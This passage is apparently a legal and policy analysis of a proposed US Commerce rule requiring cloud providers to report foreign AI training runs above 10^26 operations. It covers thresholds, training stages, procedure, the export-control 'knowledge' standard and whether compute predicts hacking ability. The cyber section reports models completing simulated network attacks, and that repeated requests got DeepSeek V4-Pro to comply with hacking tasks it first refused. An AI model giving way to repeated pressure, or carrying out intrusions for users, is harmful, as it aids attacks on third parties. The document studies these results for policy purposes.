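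Whether 60,000 chips meet the minimum depends on which peak speed the provider uses. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit numbers, and the order doesn't specify a format. The words "theoretical maximum" support using the faster speed. The words "for training AI" might support the slower one if the customer trains only with 16-bit numbers, but other developers do some of their training with 8-bit numbers, so the cluster can train AI at the faster speed. The 8-bit reading seems to me to fit the wording better, and it lowers the minimum to about 50,000 chips.

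Nvidia also advertises double that speed for calculations in which the chip can skip certain zeros. Developers rarely train large models this way, but a strict reading of "theoretical maximum" might include this speed, and then about 25,000 chips would be enough. Commerce could have avoided the problem by naming a number format. US export controls on chips instead multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so an H100 gets the same score in either format.

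Faster chips also reduce the number needed to meet the cluster condition. Nvidia's later B200 has a 16-bit peak of roughly 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, so about 44,000 of them reach 10^20. Even if Commerce never changed the condition, it would have exempted fewer customers each year as providers replaced their machines.

It is also unclear whether the condition applies to the chips a customer rents or to the whole cluster. Suppose a laboratory rents 30,000 of the 110,000 H100s on one network in a data center. Those 30,000 chips fall well short of 10^20 operations per second, but the order refers to a model trained on a cluster that "has" enough machines, and the whole cluster does. If the whole cluster counts, waiting longer would not help a customer in the largest data centers, though it would still help in smaller ones. Customers might also avoid the condition by splitting a run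 across several sites.

### What counts toward the total

Developers usually train a model in stages. After pre-training, they often fine-tune it on a smaller set of selected examples. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Commerce's definition of training covers all these stages, because the model learns from data using computing power in each one. But neither the definition nor section 7.308 specifies whether a provider should add up the computing power used across the stages.

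Suppose a foreign laboratory uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is above 10^26, but neither stage is. The order's interim threshold supports adding them, since it concerns the computing that a model "requires", and the finished model required both stages. Commerce's definition of a training run as "any process" of learning supports counting them separately, because each stage could be a run of its own. Its remark about the computing used "to pre-train" a model suggests that reinforcement learning wouldn't count at all.

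Adding up the computation used in every training stage is the better policy. Otherwise a laboratory could avoid a report by moving work from pre-training to later stages, or by dividing one long run into several shorter ones. However, a provider would have to keep a running total for each model, perhaps over many months, and might not know about stages that the customer completed on another company's machines.

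Counting all the operations used to train a model creates a different problem for customers who start with someone else's model. A small foreign company might download a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tune it with another 10^21. The finished model required more than 10^26 operations, but the company contributed almost none of them. SIIA feared that including fine-tuning would make the scope of the rule "enormous", and it asked Commerce to exclude fine-tuning altogether. That would exempt the small company, but also a laboratory that used a huge amount of computing to adapt an existing model for hacking.

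California's frontier AI law handles both cases better. Its definitions, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, also use a threshold of 10^26 operations. They count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, so the laboratory that trains in two stages would pass the threshold. But a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold, so the small company wouldn't become one just by fine-tuning someone else's model.

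Commerce could have adopted the same approach by counting all the computing that one customer uses on one model. California's version is easier to apply, though, because the duty falls on developers, who know what they have done at every stage. A cloud provider would often have to ask the customer for that information.

Some computing is hard to classify even with California's wording. In reinforcement learning, the computer may spend much of its time generating the model's attempts at a task and the rest adjusting the weights. The model can't learn without these attempts, so they should probably count, but the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token doesn't apply to them. Developers also use existing models to write training data for new ones. This happens before the new model begins learning, so it seems to fall outside Commerce's definition of training. Small experiments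 that a laboratory discards before its main run probably don't count either, since they train different models.

### Whether Commerce could set the number by interpretation

The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires US agencies to propose a binding rule and consider public comments before issuing it. The act exempts interpretive rules, which explain what an existing statute or regulation means but do not have the force of law. Commerce planned to use this exemption for its technical conditions, yet it called both the initial determination and later updates "binding".

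The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that Commerce could not lawfully set the technical conditions without public comment, because those conditions would determine which transactions providers had to report.

The objection is strong because no one could derive a figure such as 10^26 from the words "large AI model". Commerce would have to choose it from many reasonable figures. A federal appeals court considered what looks like much the same problem in *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996). A regulation required sturdy enclosures for animals, and the department had used an internal memorandum to require fences at least eight feet high around dangerous ones. The court held that the department needed public comment because it had chosen the eight-foot figure rather than derived it from the regulation's general words.

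Commerce replied that AI develops quickly and that Order 14110 told it to revise the conditions as necessary. The order gives Commerce some support, because it instructed the Secretary to "propose" the reporting regulations but to "determine" the technical conditions, which suggests that President Biden did not expect a full rulemaking for each new figure. But an executive order cannot waive a statute. The need for speed explains why Commerce wanted to avoid public comment, but it does not establish that Commerce was allowed to.

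Commerce could also point out that it had invited comments on the definition and on its process for updating the conditions. It received 522 submissions on the whole proposal, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), and some addressed the definition. Commerce had not proposed a figure, however, so commenters could recommend one, as BSA did, but couldn't estimate how many customers Commerce's own choice would affect.

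Later in 2024, Commerce asked for comments on exact thresholds for the reports that developers and cluster owners would make about their own activities, as Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes. The proposal kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters, but raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second. Both rules covered the same fast-moving technology under the same executive order, so it's hard to see why the cloud rule needed a different procedure.

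Commerce had lawful ways to move faster. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip public comment when it has good cause, such as an emergency, and exempts rules that involve a foreign affairs function. The Treasury Department regularly relies on the foreign affairs exemption when it issues sanctions regulations under IEEPA. Commerce might have used it for the technical conditions too, though a court could doubt that a reporting duty for American cloud companies mainly concerns foreign affairs.

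It would have been safer for Commerce to put the initial threshold in the proposed rule and use a short comment period for later changes. That would also have helped with BSA's complaint that providers could not rely on a benchmark that Commerce might revise at any time. For example, if Commerce lowered the threshold during a customer's training run, the provider would need to know whether the new threshold applied to that run. Commerce did not address this case. Its provision for deals that become reportable later covers changes in "the arrangements" between the parties, which do not clearly include a new government threshold.

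## Whether training compute identifies models useful for cyberattacks

A threshold of 10^26 operations is only useful if the models above it are the ones that help attackers. The models that score best on hacking tests come from companies with enormous amounts of computing power, but several foreign models that appear to have been trained with only a fraction of 10^26 operations can already carry out long stretches of a simulated attack without human help. A provider applying the interim threshold would not have had to report any of them.

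### How much computing foreign models have used

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, fell far below the threshold. It has 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a thirtieth of 10^26. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) cautions, in its own comparison of models, that the formula gives an estimate rather than a measured total. Published figures also often leave out reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek reported its chip time, about 2.7 million hours of pre-training on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. Even if every chip had always run at its full 8-bit speed, the total would have been below 2 × 10^25.

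Later Chinese models are larger. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports further training on about 15 trillion more. Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K3 gives 104 billion active parameters. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, gives 49 billion for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The table assumes that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were each trained on 36 trillion tokens, the figure Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models.

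| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 32 billion | about 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11% |
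| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10^25 | 22% |

The token assumption would have to be very wrong to change the result. Kimi K3 would reach 10^26 operations only after training on about 160 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek V4-Pro after about 340 trillion. Reinforcement learning could bring K3 to that level only if it used about three and a half times as much computing as the estimated pre-training.

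South Korea's government is also paying for national models. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to pre-train one of them for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. At 40 percent utilization, that comes to about 2.8 × 10^24 operations.

Apparently, no foreign model is known to have crossed 10^26 operations, but a company that publishes neither a model's parameter count nor the amount of its training data could have crossed that threshold without outsiders knowing. The research group Epoch AI looks for undisclosed large models partly by searching for benchmark scores as high as those of models known to exceed 10^25 operations. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but the resulting estimates can't be used to show that training compute predicts ability, because the method already assumes that it does.

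### What the hacking tests found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested some of these models on hacking tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. AISI gave the open-weight models DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese company Z.ai) 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier.

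AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a leading closed model released almost seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse.

These results don't follow the order of training compute. Z.ai reported that GLM-5, an earlier model in the same series as GLM-5.2, has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 7 × 10^24 operations. If GLM-5.2 builds on the same base, it probably beat V4-Pro with less pre-training compute.

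Kimi K3 did better than either. AISI and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it jointly, and CAISI (2026) published the results. K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, in AISI's tests in April 2026, and K3 came out that July.

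K3 was much weaker at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The testers used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent, while the leading US models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. On average, the US models gained the ability to run any code in 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 gained it in none.

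The best results so far come from American models. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) described attacks on a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while its older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

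OpenAI doesn't publish how much compute it used to train the Astra models, so their improvement at hacking could have come from more compute or equally from better data or more reinforcement learning. The result would be strong evidence for a compute threshold if more compute were the cause.

There is better evidence that training compute and hacking ability are linked in general. According to Epoch AI, training compute is a useful proxy for ability because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks. AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If both are right, a much larger training run should usually produce a better hacking model. But a provider has to decide about one customer's model, and a tendency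 across many models may not hold for that one.

The proposed definition suggests that Commerce wanted to find models that could help with an attack, and the 10^26 threshold misses nearly all of these. The threshold failed less badly if Commerce wanted models with hacking abilities that attackers could not already get elsewhere, because foreign models below it have mostly matched what American models could do some months earlier. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the best open-weight model lagged by six to seven months on hacking.

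I think the first reading fits the text better, and the lag is less reassuring than it looks. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse and ban accounts, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights. AISI's testers found that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro rarely refused hacking tasks, and when V4-Pro did refuse, repeating the request a few times got it to comply.

### Gaining ability without a larger run

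In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate the output of a stronger one. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability without repeating its training, and the computing used to train the teacher doesn't count toward the student's total. A foreign laboratory could therefore benefit from an American run of more than 10^26 operations while staying far below the threshold itself. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that distillation from Anthropic's Claude models accounted for part of K3's strength, though nowhere near all of it. The Decoder suggested that distillation might also explain why K3 was weaker at exploits. One plausible reason is that safeguards on the American models block many of the answers a student would need to copy.

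Reinforcement learning can also add a lot of ability with little computing. DeepSeek used it to turn V3 into R1, a model that works through problems at length before answering. The computing for that stage cost about $294,000, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed, that would buy 147,000 hours on H800 chips. Even at full 16-bit speed, those hours would add only about 5 × 10^23 operations, or half a percent of the threshold.

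*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) reports that R1 scored over 90 percent on a test of offensive cyber knowledge from the research organization MITRE. The test was multiple-choice, so it measured R1's knowledge more than its ability to break into a network. The network tests of 2026 are much better evidence of that ability.

Developers also keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. Fortune (2026) quotes Moonshot AI's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying that the company couldn't afford just to scale up its computing, so it had to focus on research and efficiency. Moonshot AI reports that K3's design and training methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. At that ratio, a model that would have taken 10^26 operations to train with K2's methods would take only about 4 × 10^25 with K3's, which is below the threshold.

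An attacker can also use more computing when running the finished model. AISI let models process up to 100 million tokens in each attempt at The Last Ones. An attempt using all 100 million tokens with K3 would take about 2 × 10^19 operations, assuming two operations per active parameter for each token. A million such attempts would take about as much computing as K3's estimated pre-training, but none of it would count as training.

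Repeated attempts can make a weak model much more useful. If K3's true success rate is one in ten and attempts are independent, 22 attempts give about a 90 percent chance of at least one success. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single success, and failed attempts on a real network might alert someone. But attempts are cheap, since AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

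### Large models that wouldn't help an attacker

A threshold based only on computing could also catch models with no use in hacking. The interim threshold did not test what a model could do, so a weather model trained with more than 10^26 operations would meet it. Scientific models are trained with far fewer operations than that. Google DeepMind trained its weather model GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 of Google's own AI chips, which could have performed at most about 2 × 10^22 operations in that time. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a fortieth of the threshold.

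Early image generators also took much less compute to train. The first public version of Stable Diffusion, in 2022, took about 150,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, or at most 1.7 × 10^23 operations. Newer video generators need more. Reporting one might not be a false alarm, because Commerce counted social engineering among the relevant capabilities, and a convincing fake video could help with that.

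For now, the most likely false alarms are general language models that developers have deliberately made worse at hacking. In October 2026, Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). If this worked, two models of about the same size could differ considerably in hacking ability, and measuring training compute wouldn't reveal the difference. But a user who downloads the weights might be able to train some of the ability back in, so Commerce would still have some reason to want a report.

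At a threshold of 10^26 operations, missing models that are useful for cyberattacks is a more serious problem than flagging models that are not, because there would not yet be many false alarms. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected 10 notable models above that threshold by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. These figures include American developers' models, so there would be fewer reports about foreign customers.

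### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by the AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, is the best-known defense of compute thresholds, and it accepts most of these errors. It argues that training compute is useful because regulators can measure it before a model exists, outsiders can check it, and developers can't easily reduce it without making the model less capable. A high threshold also exempts small companies, which can't afford such large runs. But Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute only as an initial filter to choose which models to examine more closely. Other evidence, such as tests of the finished model, would determine what the developer had to do.

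Training compute is a better basis for a reporting duty than for a ban. A report does not oblige Commerce to act, and a false alarm results in some paperwork and some loss of confidentiality. Being able to measure compute early is also an advantage.

A filter has to let through the models worth examining. Officials can dismiss a harmless model after reading the report on it, but they get no report on a model the filter misses. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore supports a low threshold, and 10^26 was too high for foreign models. The European Union's threshold for general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, 10^25, would probably have caught Kimi K3, but not DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 or A.X K2. To catch all of these, Commerce would have needed a threshold of about 2.5 × 10^24, just above the estimate for Evo 2. A training run of that size can cost only a few million dollars, so Commerce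 would also receive reports on many ordinary companies and perhaps some universities.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made a more basic objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data, distillation and extra computing when the model is used can all improve it without a larger training run. Scaling laws, which relate training compute to performance, mainly predict a model's average error on text, which is a poor guide to when it will acquire a particular dangerous skill. Hooker recommended thresholds that change as new models are released, combined with other measures of risk.

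The evidence since then has mostly supported Hooker about the models that a compute threshold misses. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 benefited from the kinds of improvement that Hooker's paper described. The evidence fits Heim and Koessler better at the top of the ranking, where companies with very large computing budgets still lead.

An alternative to a compute threshold is a threshold for hacking ability itself. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed thresholds of this kind that AI companies have adopted. Amazon's, for example, is met if a model would let a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. Jackson and colleagues found that company thresholds typically aren't based on specific threats, and called for numerical thresholds that combine test results with evidence about how attackers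 behave.

A capability threshold would fit Commerce's stated concern much better, but a cloud provider could hardly apply one. The provider would need a finished or partly trained model, the customer's permission to test it, and staff who knew how. Even developers struggle to tell whether a model has crossed such a threshold. OpenAI calls a model's cyber capability "Critical" if, among other things, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working exploits for them without human help. While preparing to release Astra, the company said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level.

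De Gregorio sensibly suggests that regulators keep compute thresholds but adjust them for individual models when tests show more or less danger than their training compute implied. Under the proposed rule, the provider could have reported the size of the training run and left the testing to the government. CAISI, part of Commerce, has since shown that it can do such tests, at least on models it can access.

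### What the power to update the threshold could fix

Commerce planned to revise its technical conditions as AI changed, which answers the complaint that 10^26 operations was the wrong threshold. It could have lowered the threshold once DeepSeek-V3 appeared, or gradually as training became more efficient. It could also have raised it to keep the number of reports manageable as large models became more common, as Epoch AI says regulators using compute thresholds may have to do. These reasons for updating conflict, so Commerce would have had to decide whether it was worse to miss models useful for cyberattacks or to collect reports on models that weren't.

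Updating the threshold also takes time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the hacking tasks leading models could reliably complete had been doubling in length every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, task length would grow almost sixfold between annual revisions. Commerce would usually learn that the threshold was too high from tests of a finished model, when it was too late to ask for an early report on that model.

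Changing the threshold would help much less with distillation and low-compute reinforcement learning. Commerce would have to set the threshold below 5 × 10^23 operations for the stage that produced R1 to require a report by itself, and at that level it would receive reports on a great many harmless models. No training threshold can catch an attacker who downloads a finished model and runs it many times.

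Executive Order 14110 let Commerce choose technical conditions other than the amount of computing used. Commerce could have set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on hacking tasks, as the order did for biological models. That would have covered a small specialized model that falls below 10^26 operations. But the provider would have had to know what data the customer was using, which is much harder to find out than how many chips the customer has rented.

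## Deciding what a provider legally knows

A provider would have to report to Commerce only when it has "knowledge" of a covered transaction. Commerce chose a broader legal meaning than the everyday one, in which a company that merely suspects what a customer is doing doesn't know it. In section 7.301, the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted the definition in 15 CFR 772.1, part of the Export Administration Regulations, which control exports from the United States.

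### The export-control definition

Under 772.1, a company has knowledge of a circumstance if it:

- has positive knowledge that the circumstance exists
- has positive knowledge that it is substantially certain to occur
- is aware of a high probability that it exists or will occur

A provider has positive knowledge of a training run if the customer's engineers tell it that the run is under way. A run is substantially certain to occur if the customer has signed a contract for it, paid for the chips and set a start date. A provider that has not been told about a run may still be aware of a high probability of one from other facts, such as the customer's business and the size of its order.

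Under the definition, officials infer that awareness from a company's "conscious disregard" of facts it knew or its "willful avoidance" of facts. For example, an account manager disregards a fact by reading an email about a huge training run and deleting it, and avoids facts by telling the customer to stop sending such emails.

According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a blog on corporate law enforcement, the US law against bribing foreign officials has used the high-probability test since 1988, and the export rules have used it since 1996. The Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws, has a similar test but makes an exception for anyone who actually believes the fact is untrue. The definition in 772.1 has no such exception, so a provider with that belief has less protection under it.

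No one has put a number on "high probability". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to clarify the phrase in *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), which proposed replacing it with "more likely than not" and asking what a reasonable person in the company's position would conclude. BIS said the new phrase would not change its practice, because exporters already treated the two as equivalent. But commenters on the definition most often said that the revisions were substantive changes. BIS withdrew the proposal in a Federal Register notice (2006), concluding that it would not make companies' responsibilities clearer.

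The difference could matter for a training report, because a provider has to know several things at once. Suppose it thinks each of three things is 80 percent likely: the customer is acting for a foreign company, the customer is training a model rather than running a finished one, and the run will exceed the threshold. If these are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, which is barely more likely than not and hard to call a high probability.

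### How BIS applies the standard to exporters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells exporters to look for "red flags", meaning circumstances that should make them suspect an improper buyer, use or destination. Examples in its guidance include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers and a buyer who is evasive about what a product is for. An exporter that sees no red flags may rely on what the customer says and has no duty to investigate further. If it sees one, it must ask about it, and if it proceeds without a good explanation, it risks a finding that it had knowledge.

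BIS also warns exporters not to "self-blind". For example, a company may not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product. BIS usually treats a policy of avoiding bad news as a reason for a harsher penalty.

One employee's knowledge can count as the company's. When BIS charged Amplifier Research with "acting with knowledge" of illegal exports, the Export Law Blog pointed out that the definition of knowledge doesn't explain when a company, as opposed to a person, knows something. A 2025 case against Cadence, which makes chip-design software, shows how employees' knowledge can implicate a company. Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university that was under US restrictions. According to the Justice Department, the university bought under another name, and Cadence's head of sales in China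 told colleagues to use its real name only in Chinese. Cadence was prosecuted even though some employees had hidden the facts from its export compliance staff.

A cloud provider would face the same problem on a smaller scale. If a customer describes its training plans to a salesperson, the provider probably knows about them even if nobody tells the office that files reports.

BIS has since applied the standard to AI training. In May 2025 it warned companies that they may need a license to provide advanced chips or support from US persons for training AI models on behalf of parties headquartered in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that such training is itself a red flag. The company must then consider whether it knows that the model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.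 Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* notes that BIS repeated its warning about self-blinding. A BIS official said the agency planned larger penalties where red flags were present or a company's checks were inadequate, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way, Law Firms Say* (2025).

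### "Knows or should know"

The preamble to the cloud proposal seems to set a stricter standard than section 7.308. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that a provider commits a violation if it fails to tell Commerce about a covered transaction that it "knows or should know" of.

"Should know" is the usual language of negligence. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, distinguishes it from "reason to know", which appears in 772.1 as a variant of "know". A person has reason to know a fact if a reasonable person with the same information would infer it, and should know it if reasonable care would have led them to find it out. A provider that never asked what a customer was doing might have no reason to know about a training run, but Commerce could argue that it should have known.

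There are good reasons to doubt that Commerce meant to impose a negligence test. Section 7.308 requires "knowledge", and a court would normally give the regulation more weight than its preamble. The preamble's sentence is also loosely drafted, since it refers to customers "obtaining or using" a large model, whereas the reporting duty concerns training one. BIS had already tried and failed to add a reasonable-person test to the same definition. U.S. Treasury's *Knowledge* (2024) shows that the department made "reason to know" a separate kind of knowledge when it wanted a broader standard for its rules on American investment abroad.

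Section 7.309 prohibits failing to submit a required report, and a provider without knowledge of a training run has no report to submit. The section adds some confusion because it does not mention the provider's state of mind. The missing reference to state of mind would matter more to a provider that knew about the run but forgot to file.

Commerce should have removed "should know" from the preamble or put it in the regulation. A company facing a penalty could fairly complain that it had relied on the binding text.

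### Knowing that something could happen

Another difficulty is what the provider must know. A covered transaction is one that "results or could result" in the training of a reportable model. A provider can be certain that a transaction could result in such training while thinking it unlikely.

Suppose 50 foreign customers each rent enough chips for a reportable training run, but only five are doing one. The provider knows that each of the 50 deals could result in such a run. Read literally, section 7.308 would require 50 reports, 45 of them about customers doing something else. The knowledge requirement would then barely limit the duty to report.

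Commerce's examples support a narrower reading. In Example 2, the American investor has reason to believe that the foreign company "intends" to train a reportable model. In Example 3, the American company has reason to believe that its client's model "will in fact" qualify. Both examples involve more than a possibility of training. Under the narrower reading, "could" covers plans that might fail or change, but the provider must still be aware of a high probability that the customer intends to train a reportable model.

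That is the better reading, but the preamble makes it less certain by describing the duty as covering transactions that "could allow" a foreign person to train such a model, since any sufficiently large rental could. Commerce could have fixed this by replacing "could result" with "is intended to result", but the rule would then have missed customers whose intentions were unclear.

### Warning signs for training

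Commerce asked commenters which red flags, if any, should create a presumption that a foreign person is training a reportable model, but it didn't propose any. The definition of "Red Flag" in section 7.301 doesn't help, because it covers only signs of malicious cyber activity, and training a model isn't malicious in itself.

A presumption would also be stronger than the export guidance. An exporter that sees a red flag has to ask questions and can proceed if the answers are good, whereas a cloud provider that saw one would have to treat the customer as training a reportable model unless it could show otherwise. Commerce did not say what evidence would be enough.

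The export list would be a poor starting point because many of its red flags involve a mismatch between the buyer and the product, as with the bakery and the lasers. A foreign AI laboratory that rents 50,000 AI chips is buying what one would expect it to buy. That might reassure an exporter, but it is the best reason to think that a training report is due. The flags about evasive customers apply more easily, as does the one about buyers who decline routine installation or training, since a laboratory hiding its work might refuse technical help.

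A useful list would probably begin with the number of chips, the length of the rental and the customer's line of business, all of which the provider has on file. Technical signs, such as patterns of power use, could supplement it.

### Whether the provider has to look

Section 7.308 does not require providers to monitor customers. If 772.1 means the same for clouds as for exporters, a provider with no warning signs can rely on what its customers tell it without inquiring further. This rewards providers for not asking. A provider that asks every large customer about its plans will learn of reportable runs and have to file reports, while a competitor that never asks may file none. Customers who dislike being reported would have a reason to choose the competitor.

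The rule against willful avoidance limits that advantage less than it may seem to. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that willful blindness requires a person both to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A provider that never thought to ask about intended use meets neither condition, though one that removed the question from its order form because the answers were causing trouble probably meets both.

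Other parts of the proposal suggest that Commerce expected providers to look for reportable transactions. The yearly certification would cover a provider's procedures for identifying them, as well as its detection tools. Commerce could also assess a provider that seemed likely to have customers making them, and recommend changes. The law firm Kelley Drye concluded in *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024) that providers would need to build procedures for finding reportable transactions. Another firm, Akin Gump, described the proposal as imposing "monitoring" obligations.

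Commerce set a minimum standard for identity checks but not for these procedures, which providers would only have to describe. A provider exempt from the identity rules would not have to file the certification, so it would have no written duty to detect training, even though it would still have to report it.

The standard is best read as requiring a provider to question some customers but not to inspect their work. Anyone planning a reportable run within a few months needs to order tens of thousands of chips, which is unusual enough to count as a warning sign. The provider would then have to ask what the chips are for. Nothing in the definition suggests that it must examine the customer's code or data if the answer is plausible.

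Even this is uncertain, because Commerce adopted only the definition in 772.1, not the guidance that explains it. BIS says in the guidance that the document does not "change or interpret" the export rules. A cloud provider therefore couldn't be sure that Commerce would let it rely on a customer's answer, or that a large order would count as a warning sign.

### Four customers

Suppose that Commerce kept a threshold of 10^26 operations, and that all four of the following customers are foreign.

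Suppose a laboratory tells its provider that it will train a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, all of them active, on 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens, and then by six, gives 1.35 × 10^26 operations. This easy case closely resembles Commerce's Example 1. The provider knows of the plan and must report it, even if the customer never mentioned the total. If the provider claimed that no one did the multiplication, that would look like conscious disregard of known facts.

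Another customer reserves 100,000 H100 chips for two months and says nothing about its plans. At 40 percent utilization, the chips could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in 60 days, so the customer would reach the threshold by training one model on half of them. The customer might instead run a finished model for millions of users, or train many small ones. The two-month term makes a training run more likely, because a company with users to serve would normally need the chips for longer.

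Whether this is a high probability depends on the customer. It probably is for a known developer of large models, but probably not for a bank or a film studio. Either way, the provider should ask. If the customer gives a specific and believable answer, such as that it is rendering a film, the provider can probably rely on it. If the customer refuses to answer, the provider should report.

The next customer announces in a press release that it is training a frontier model, but tells its provider nothing. If an account manager reads the release, the provider knows its contents. The provider still has to connect the announcement to its own machines, since the customer may be training the model on another cloud. "Frontier" is also a marketing term, and several leading foreign models appear to have needed far less than 10^26 operations. The announcement would probably be enough to establish legal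 knowledge if the customer also had a very large rental with the provider, but not if the rental were small.

If nobody at the provider reads the release, whether the provider has knowledge may depend on the wording of the standard. Under 772.1, the provider has neither disregarded a fact it knew nor avoided one on purpose. Under "should know", Commerce could argue that any careful company follows the news about its largest customers. BIS has made a similar argument against an exporter, in a charging letter that relied on a tip from an outside source to show knowledge. GW Thompson Law criticized the letter for not addressing whether the recipient had read the tip. A tip sent to the company is better evidence of knowledge than a public press release, but the letter suggests that providers shouldn't count on BIS to read the standard narrowly. If someone reads the release only after the run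 has finished, the provider must still report, because the preamble covers transactions it has already engaged in.

The last customer insists on a contract that forbids the provider to inspect the customer's workloads. Companies have honest reasons to want this, such as protecting medical records or trade secrets, so the clause alone doesn't show that training is probable. Accepting the clause isn't willful avoidance either, if the provider did so to protect the customer's data. It would be different if the provider suggested the clause to a laboratory it already suspected, or advertised to foreign laboratories that it would never learn what they were training.

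Under the clause, the provider still knows how many chips the customer has rented and for how long, and it can ask what they are for without inspecting anything. A sensible provider would accept the ban on inspection but add a term requiring the customer to disclose any training run above the threshold. If a customer rents 100,000 chips and refuses that term, the provider has a strong reason to suspect such a run.

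### Critics and their remedies

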